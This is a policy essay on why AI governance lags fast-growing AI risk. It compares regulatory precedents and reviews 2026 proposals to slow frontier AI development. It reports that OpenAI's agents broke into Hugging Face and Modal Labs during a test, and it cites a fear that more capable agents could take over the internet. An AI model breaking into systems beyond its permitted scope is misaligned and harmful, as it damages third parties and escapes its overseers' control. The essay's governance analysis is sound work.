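No legislature could have acted so quickly. But OpenAI was responding partly to a failure, as well as to the threshold. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident in July, when the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also decided for itself how long to pause and when it had done enough to resume.

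Companies have changed their thresholds as well as followed them. Eight days before Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any such move publicly. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), from a blog critical of the industry, points out that the companies write the thresholds, run the tests and judge their own compliance. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

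These policies help distinguish lag caused by slow procedure from lag with other causes. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between 2 April and 8 July 2026, about one a month. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build a system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers. The company judges that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. A developer doesn't have to persuade a parliament, so it can evidently revise rules and improve tests fast enough for models that change every few months.

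Speed did not solve two other problems. The tests often concluded only that the company could not rule out a risk, which is a weaker signal than a share index that everyone can see. And nobody outside the company could make it keep to its threshold when a rival pressed ahead. The first problem supports the argument from late knowledge, and the second supports the argument from competition.

### Delegated updating

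Legislators can let another body update the details of a law. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have to adopt an amendment to add a new chemical, and the amendment binds only those that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an adjustment instead. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that meets further conditions to protect both richer and poorer countries. About six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it.

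Countries used both procedures at the same meetings, which makes for an unusually fair comparison.

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |

If a risk doubled every four months, it would grow fourfold in eight months and about 80-fold in twenty-five. The adjustments to the Montreal Protocol were also substantial. The original treaty required richer countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. The London adjustments required them to stop by 2000, and the Copenhagen adjustments moved that deadline up to 1996.

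The harm fell, as did the lag. By 2023 the world had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty banned. But the ozone layer heals slowly, and scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to last until about 2066. Governments had advantages that AI regulators lack. A few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists used such measurements to show that somebody was still releasing a banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

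The AI Act has a similar procedure. The European Commission can change the compute threshold for general-purpose models by a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts under powers granted in a law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. A risk that doubled every four months would grow to between 1.7 and 2.8 times its initial size during that period, in addition to any growth while the Commission was drafting. This is fast compared with the thirty-nine months that the original Act took.

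The Commission can move faster still with a single model, because it can decide that the model poses systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). But Caputo doubts that officials have the resources to examine every model, so the threshold will probably matter more in practice than the Act's wording implies. He also points out that the Act's duties apply to "models", although systems and agents built from several parts may become a larger source of risk. The Commission can't redefine the Act's basic terms by delegated act, much as an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can't add a new chemical.

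The Act leaves more of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. That was more than two months late, but less than ten months after the first meeting and three weeks before the duties began. Most leading American developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The technical standards for high-risk systems, by contrast, were so late that lawmakers postponed the duties for those systems.

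Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, thinks the EU has not gone nearly far enough. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 and concluded that they have "sensors without reflexes". About three-quarters require someone to collect data on the law's effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Six of the eight make reviews conditional, with phrases such as "where appropriate". Only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight, and reviews are usually three to five years apart. The AI Act requires a yearly review of its lists of banned and high-risk uses, but the Commission decides whether to act on the results.

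Schrepel would keep basic principles and liability in the main law and put technical thresholds in rules that officials can change quickly. Developers would continuously send regulators machine-readable data. Once the data passed a threshold, national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could each start a review, so one reluctant institution could not block a review. Regulators in different fields would also have to share what they learned.

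His proposal would probably shorten recognition and decision, but it requires somebody to choose the thresholds in advance, which doesn't fit easily with his premise that new AI abilities emerge in ways nobody can predict. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared how American, Chinese and EU frameworks provide for change and found that none specified what kind of information would trigger it. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't cover every contingency and open-ended standards leave room for surprises. However, such standards also give regulators the discretion to do nothing.

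Quick updating can weaken rules too. The EU's fastest change to the AI Act so far mainly postponed its duties.

### Fixed cycles and changes approved in advance

Vaccine makers keep up with an influenza virus that changes every year by updating the vaccine on a fixed schedule. Since the late 1990s, the World Health Organization has recommended which strains to include twice a year, in February for the next northern winter and in September for the southern one. Laboratories in more than 120 countries supply samples. Manufacturers then need about six months to produce doses. They don't have to repeat full clinical trials, because regulators have already approved the way they make the vaccine.

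The results vary. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 60% in the winter of 2010–11 but by only 19% in 2014–15, when the dominant strain had changed after the February meeting. In April 2009, scientists identified a new pandemic strain. Manufacturers started work on a separate vaccine, but Americans didn't get the first doses until October, when infections peaked. The cycle handles gradual change fairly well, but a sudden jump can do most of its damage before enough vaccine is available.

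A legislature could likewise require a regulator to revise its tests for frontier models every six months. If each revision took effect with information that was already six months old, and the risk doubled every four months, the risk would be between 2.8 and 8 times the level the tests assumed. This is tolerable for some risks, and far better than the factor of 4,096 in the earlier example of reviews every three years. With a fixed date, officials also don't have to argue over whether a review is necessary.

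Companies that make medical AI can get some future changes approved in advance. A company that significantly changes the software in a medical device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which can take months. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the original product. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, so there has been little time to find out whether patients benefit.

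This could suit frontier models, because developers update them so often. A regulator might let a company release new versions as long as they stayed within agreed limits on a set of safety tests, and require a full evaluation only when a version exceeded those limits. But a plan can only cover changes that somebody has thought of. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can specify that it will retrain the program on scans from more hospitals. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2026) describes, as an aspiration, medical agents that improve by interacting with their surroundings. A plan for these would be much harder to write, because the company would not know in advance what the next change would be.

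### Rules for a whole class

Sometimes regulators do better to write a broader rule than to keep updating a list. European countries reported 24 new psychoactive drugs to the EU's early warning system in 2009 and 101 in 2014. Chemists made many of these by slightly altering a banned molecule so that shops could sell the result legally.

Britain first tried to add new drugs to its banned list faster. From November 2011, ministers could ban a drug for up to a year while advisers studied it, but sellers switched to drugs that weren't yet banned. The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force from 26 May 2016, instead banned the supply of any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. Selling a new drug for its effects is now illegal from the day a chemist invents it, without any delay for listing.

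Harm fell much less clearly. The Home Office's 2018 review found that 332 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. Among people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales, the share who had used one in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2% in the first year. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among prisoners and homeless people. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018 and 258 in 2021. Deaths might have risen more without the Act, but the rise shows that the slow list was only part of the problem.

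The broad definition also caused trouble in court. In August 2017, a judge ordered the acquittal of a man accused of planning to supply nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, ruling that it counted as a medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading two months later.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent works similarly, because it covers what a system does, whichever technique it uses. Rules like this work best when a court can recognise the forbidden effect. A judge can look at an image, and a laboratory can test whether a powder acts on the brain. A ban on "dangerously capable" models would be much harder to enforce, because experts don't agree on how to identify them.

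### Private regulators and rules for companies

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) doubts that any government agency could keep up with frontier AI. He argues that agencies are slow to adopt new technology, that legislators often underfund them, and that developers may not trust them with sensitive commercial information. His example of underfunding is the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which had old computer systems and too little money even though both parties in Congress supported the controls.

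Ball would let the government license several private bodies to set and check safety standards. Joining one would be voluntary. If a developer joined and met the standard, victims could not sue it for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete with each other, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from doing so through leniency.

American nuclear power has the most encouraging record of this kind. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect their plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though the institute wasn't solely responsible for the fall. It also had a public regulator behind it. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute criticised the managers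 of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The managers lost their jobs only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

Credit rating agencies show the danger of letting companies choose who assesses them. From 1975, American financial regulators relied on ratings from a few approved private firms. Banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if they didn't like the ones they got. Moody's eventually downgraded to junk 73% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. AI developers that can choose their own regulator would have a similar influence over it. And because joining is voluntary under Ball's plan, the least careful developers might prefer to stay out and risk lawsuits.

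Ball also suggests applying rules to companies rather than to models, which would work with a public regulator as well. Most rules for frontier AI apply to models above some threshold, but developers change their models almost weekly, and thresholds designed before reasoning models arrived missed some of those models. Under Ball's approach, a regulator could oversee all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its research practices and security. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only before release could have missed the danger.

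Company-based rules don't become outdated as quickly, but they cover less and less of the risk. Ball estimates that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. A dangerous capability that costs $100 million to develop today might cost $10 million next year and $1 million the year after, when many more groups could afford it. Overseeing a few leading companies would then give governments a year or two of warning to prepare other defences.

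### Deadlines, defaults and missing measurements

Karen Kornbluh (2026), a former US ambassador to the OECD, combines several of these devices in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, published on 30 November. She wants Congress to write companies' main duties into law instead of leaving an agency to derive them from vague language. Developers would have to prove to independent testers that their models met safety standards. She cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. She also cites a report for California's governor that proposes having state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest developers.

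Her most useful addition is that Congress would write default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses the deadline for its own. She takes this from a 1984 law that prohibited companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground after a series of dates between 1986 and 1990, unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set treatment standards by then. The EPA published all five sets of standards within about a month of their dates, although it had met only 17% of its deadlines under the Clean Air Act. Industry also had an interest in prompt standards, because the default ban would have been worse for it.

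OpenAI has proposed the opposite default. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would have the government's AI testing centre evaluate the most capable models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line review for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The check would therefore be weakest when the centre was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would delay developers somewhat but prevent an underfunded agency from holding up a safe model forever.

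Khan's main finding is a problem for every fast framework. The blueprint specifies the quick legal steps much more fully than the measurements they depend on. Congress could override state AI laws the day its own law took effect. But no agreed method exists for measuring loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself, and the blueprint leaves the testing centre to develop such methods later with the companies' help. It doesn't define "severe risk" either, although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. If Congress acted in that order, it could override California's working law years before the federal replacement was ready.

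Definitions alone can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, according to Khan, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. The six months in Kelly's plan therefore look optimistic for less familiar dangers. Kornbluh's defaults would put pressure on the agency, but they can't supply a missing test. Congress had a simple default for hazardous waste, which was to keep it out of the ground. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to forbid the release of unevaluated frontier models, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an evaluation.

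Other parts of the work could go quickly. Legislators can copy existing laws that protect whistleblowers and use the reports that developers already publish as a template for compulsory ones. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers in the United States, government testers might be ready sooner than a new industry of private assessors, and that they would be more independent. They would need money, however, and Kornbluh puts the testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the FDA's oversight of drugs. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million.

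### What the successes share

Faster cycles worked where people already knew the hazard and could measure it, and where someone had the power to act. All three conditions held for stock exchanges in March 2020 and for the countries that tightened the Montreal Protocol. Speed helped less when one was missing. British police could act against new drugs immediately, but dealers were harder to control than shops. Flu experts had a good meeting schedule in 2009, but the new virus was still unknown when they met in February.

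Different AI dangers meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Danger | Known hazard | Agreed signal | Authority able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people without consent | Yes | Yes, the image itself | Yes, under the EU's ban |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Partly, from tests and incidents | Developers, and in part the EU |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Its likely form is disputed | No | Mainly the developers |

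A well-drafted rule may be enough for the first danger. Faster cycles could plausibly suffice for cyberattacks, since tests give some warning and a law could make the companies' voluntary thresholds binding. Legislators can create an authority whenever they agree to, so the lack of one is a flaw in the current design.

A missing signal is a different kind of obstacle, because researchers have to invent the measurement before anyone can attach a trigger to it. Khan expects tests for loss of control and self-improving AI to take years to develop.

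Some harm was also tolerable in the successful cases. The ozone layer thinned for years before the limits took effect, and flu kills people even when the vaccine is a good match. Governments could learn from that damage and tighten the rules, but a faster cycle would not help after an irreversible failure of an AI system.

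## Slowing the technology instead of speeding up governance

The gap between a risk and its rules depends on how old the rules are and how fast the risk doubles. Faster governance cycles keep the rules newer. *Deliberate slowing*, or holding back a technology's development so that checking and rule-making can keep up, makes the risk take longer to double. It can also help with dangers that nobody can measure yet, because it gives researchers more time to invent tests for them.

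The most discussed way to slow AI is to require developers to wait for a set period after training a new model before using it to help build the next one.

### What a wait does to the doubling time

Suppose each generation of models takes four months to build and doubles some risk. If all work on the next generation stopped during a 60-day wait, the doubling time would rise from four months to six. But the developer's staff could carry on with the previous model. Let r be the speed of research with the old model as a fraction of its speed with the new one. A wait of W months then lengthens a generation that would have taken G months to

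G + W(1 − r).

The table compares a complete stop (r = 0) with an old model that is 80% as useful (r = 0.8). It also shows how far the risk would outgrow year-old rules.

| Wait | Doubling time if research stops (months) | Growth in a year | Doubling time if research continues at 80% (months) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 8.0 times | 4.0 | 8.0 times |
| 14 days | 4.5 | 6.5 times | 4.1 | 7.6 times |
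| 60 days | 6.0 | 4.0 times | 4.4 | 6.6 times |
| 90 days | 7.0 | 3.3 times | 4.6 | 6.1 times |

If the old model is nearly as good as the new one, even a 90-day wait makes little difference. A wait does more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. If a generation took one month and the old model was half as fast, a 60-day wait would double the doubling time. Amodei, the best-known supporter of a wait, is thinking of this sort of runaway loop when he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

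AI's contribution to research is still limited. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On that figure, removing AI from the research altogether would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 6.8 months. A wait would have a smaller effect, because it would remove only the newest model.

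The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, has made more detailed estimates. Lifland (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of several measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model up to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

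| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The delay is still short because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures depend on the same uncertain forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the 60–90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

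A 126-day delay is about one doubling if the doubling time is four months. Rules ready on a given date would then apply to a risk roughly half as large as it would have been without the delay.

Limits on computing power would slow research whatever approach it takes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers use no more than 15% of their computing power for research into new capabilities, down from 64% for their illustrative developer. They roughly estimate that this would gain a year if it began in January 2027. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple theoretical model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow 2.8 times in the year after a rule was written, instead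 of 8 times. But the model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating through better software alone, the possibility that many supporters of a slowdown fear most.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap on AI R&D compute to slow research immediately and a deployment lag to have more effect in the long run. They would combine the two if politics allowed.

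### The proposals of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, during a test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted these mechanisms for possible later use and did not ask anyone to slow down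 yet. They also did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it.

On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework at once. Its five signatories had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. The companies would negotiate the terms together, and third parties would verify compliance, until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. The signatories still wanted laws, but they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Verification would help developers who would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. It would do less to restrain a developer that profits from racing whatever the others do, because the plan includes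 no penalty.

Later that month, Amodei, who had asked for compulsory testing in June, argued for the first time that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The July break-in also worried him, because he thought a group of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

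Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Amodei did not want to halt training, but thought that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

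In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The full bill has not become law.

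In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a federal law. The law would include risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. After a defined administrative process, the government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

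Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it can still use the model for safety research if it considers this safe, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files needed to run it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic may well lose a lot by waiting, but the effect on dangerous capabilities seems small. Lifland estimates a delay of two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates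 it.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested setting evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Any such limit would require an agreed way to measure intelligence.

A California bill introduced in December, SB 27, would turn two of these ideas into law from 1 April 2027. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model in that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. The attorney general could seek court orders and daily fines. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

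| Proposal | What would set it off | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Not specified | Not specified |
| State legislators' statement, September | Nothing further, since it would start at once | Nobody, though third parties would verify it |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Superintelligent AI or listed "precursor" traits | The federal government |
| Amodei's legal wait, November | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | A federal agency yet to be chosen |
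| Anthropic's own wait, November | A model that advances the frontier | Anthropic |
| California's SB 27, December | A change to the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations | California's attorney general |

### Who would control the brake

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is that leading companies will write rules that shut out competitors. Sacks also argued that Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 training operations could affect smaller developers. Radar Digital points out that the framework Anthropic published in June covers only companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That addresses the concern well for start-ups, but less well for medium-sized rivals,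 which would have less revenue to pay for assessments and audits. The wait itself would mostly burden the company with the best model, so it is an odd choice for a leader trying to protect its position.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic means it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company's earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed to go public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends to commercial pressure. Anthropic's shares still closed almost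 16% higher on the day of the announcement, partly because technology stocks were recovering and the company had joined some large share indexes.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry supervise itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the industry's funders do, the evaluators are not independent, and if they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, they will soon apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would look more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud Andersen failed to stop.

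The November plan answers part of this, because the law would require access and the government could block a model. Until Congress passes such a law, Karpf is right that developers are in control, since Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes. Even under a law, the evaluators would need a source of funding, such as a fee that developers pay to the government.

Somebody also has to check that a developer is waiting, which is harder than checking whether it has released a product. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a patched model is needed to counter one already doing damage. A fingerprint proves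 which version the developer filed and when, but it doesn't reveal secret use of the model, so the auditor would also need access to the developer's records.

Larsen and Dean would have independent auditors verify how developers divide their computing power. Under SB 27, such verification would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and would pick the method that made its research share look smallest. A complete stop to research would be easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, making companies use all their computing power to run existing models.

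### Rivals abroad

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day wait delayed American developers by 126 days and did not delay Chinese developers, that lead would shrink by between a third and two-thirds.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down and still speed up later. The argument is weaker if chip export controls fail, or if China can pool its computing power while American companies cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier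 Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and can take reasonable precautions.

These replies defend a slowdown of months. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than any American lead, so China would have to take part. He would pause research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic even about restraint within one country, but argues that governments have real leverage because AI development relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain.

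Olle Häggström, a critic of the whole race, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally rather than wait for others. He calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six more generations would delay the outcome by 84 days, assuming that no research happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock, who allow for continuing research, estimate 37 days.

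### What slowing costs and what it leaves undone

Slower progress postpones benefits as well as risks. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. The think tank IFP warns that slowing could delay economic growth and new technologies. It would therefore set thresholds in advance for the automation of AI research, and encourage companies to shift resources away from the riskiest activities only if they crossed a threshold. Some of those resources would go into new uses of existing AI.

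How much is lost depends on what developers have to stop doing. Under SB 27, a company could still sell a new model during the wait, so patients and businesses would lose little of that model's benefit, but the better models that follow would reach them later.

A developer can also make more room for safety research by taking computing power from customers instead of slowing the technology. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In one version, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly at the start, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 25% to 14% without delaying any new capability. Cutting capability research as well lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point under the best rule tested. But the regulator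 in the model limits how long any capability can be delayed and how much customers can lose, so the result is weak evidence about a slowdown of several years.

A wait between frontier models would do even less about AI that people already use. The EU's late standards for high-risk systems would not have been finished any sooner, and someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejected would be no better off. A wait might not have prevented the July break-in either, because that happened during a test, and developers would keep testing new models in the meantime. Slowing does give governments more time to deal with such problems, if someone uses it to finish the standards and staff the authorities.

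### Whether a brake counts as a better framework

Suppose the fastest legitimate procedure takes 15 months, and society can tolerate eight times the risk its rules assumed. If risk doubles every four months, the longest safe lag is 12 months, so no change to procedure can prevent a harmful lag. If slowing the technology lengthened the doubling time to six months, the safe lag would rise to 18 months, and the same procedure would be fast enough. A 60-day wait at each doubling would achieve this if all research stopped during the wait. If research continued at 80% speed, the safe lag would be only about 13 months, which is still shorter than the procedure.

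If an effective brake counts as part of a framework, the harmful lag in this example is not structural in the strict sense. There is a good case for counting it, because a compulsory wait is a rule like any other. Drug regulators already make companies wait for approval, and aviation authorities can ground aircraft. People regard both powers as governance.

Someone could still object that slowing a technology changes the problem instead of solving it. The structural claim would then be that no framework can keep up with AI without slowing it down. That claim is easier to defend because it excludes the most direct remedy. But it is also much weaker, since a harmful lag might then result from a decision not to slow AI down.

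Slowing the technology would not eliminate the lag, because even a complete pause would begin after some risks had already appeared. But a pause could stop the gap from growing while the rules caught up.

A measure to slow the technology also has to become law, and the risk keeps growing while legislators debate it. Suppose such a measure lengthens a risk's doubling time from four months to six.

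| Brake takes effect | Growth of the risk over two years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 16 times |
| After one year | 32 times |
| After two years | 64 times |

The arguments about late knowledge, legitimacy and competition therefore also apply to slowing the technology. Starting SB 27's limits on 1 April 2027 would be very fast for a legislature, but Lifland and his co-authors worry that it could be too late. One of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers by May 2027, much earlier than many other forecasters expect.

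One advantage of a brake is that legislators have to agree on it only once, whereas faster cycles have to succeed with each new danger. Legislators could also agree on it before they are sure they need it by setting a trigger in advance, which is close to what the employees asked for in July. The trigger would still need updating. SB 27 exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and better methods may already let developers train a small model that outperforms the older, larger ones they would be allowed to use.

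### What would have to change

For frameworks to close the gap, at least for the fastest-growing risks, governments and developers would have to change five things:

- **Early measurement.** Regulators would need to know how much AI is speeding up research before the resulting models are finished. SB 27 would make the largest developers publish employee surveys on this. Tests would probably need more time as models improve, because annawang expects faults involving groups of agents or long tasks to be harder to find quickly.
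- **Authority to act on partial evidence.** Lifland expects disputes over whether to block a model to be unavoidable, given how poorly anyone can assess the risks. An agency that had to prove danger first would usually act too late. It could instead issue short stop orders that lapse unless it renews them with published reasons.
- **Independent power to stop.** Somebody whom the developer doesn't pay would have to be able to halt training and internal use, as well as public release. Under SB 27 as drafted, the regulator could not audit developers itself before outside verification began.
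- **Agreement among rivals.** One federal law could bind all the leading American developers at the same time. A slowdown of several years would also need China, and a way for each country to check what the other was doing with its chips.
- **Reversibility.** Developers would have to secure a model's weights before training it, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Governments would have to be able to release the brake safely, too. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to a burst of rapid progress later if it ends suddenly, or developers evade it, and they can catch up to where they would have been. Lifting the limit in stages would make that less likely.
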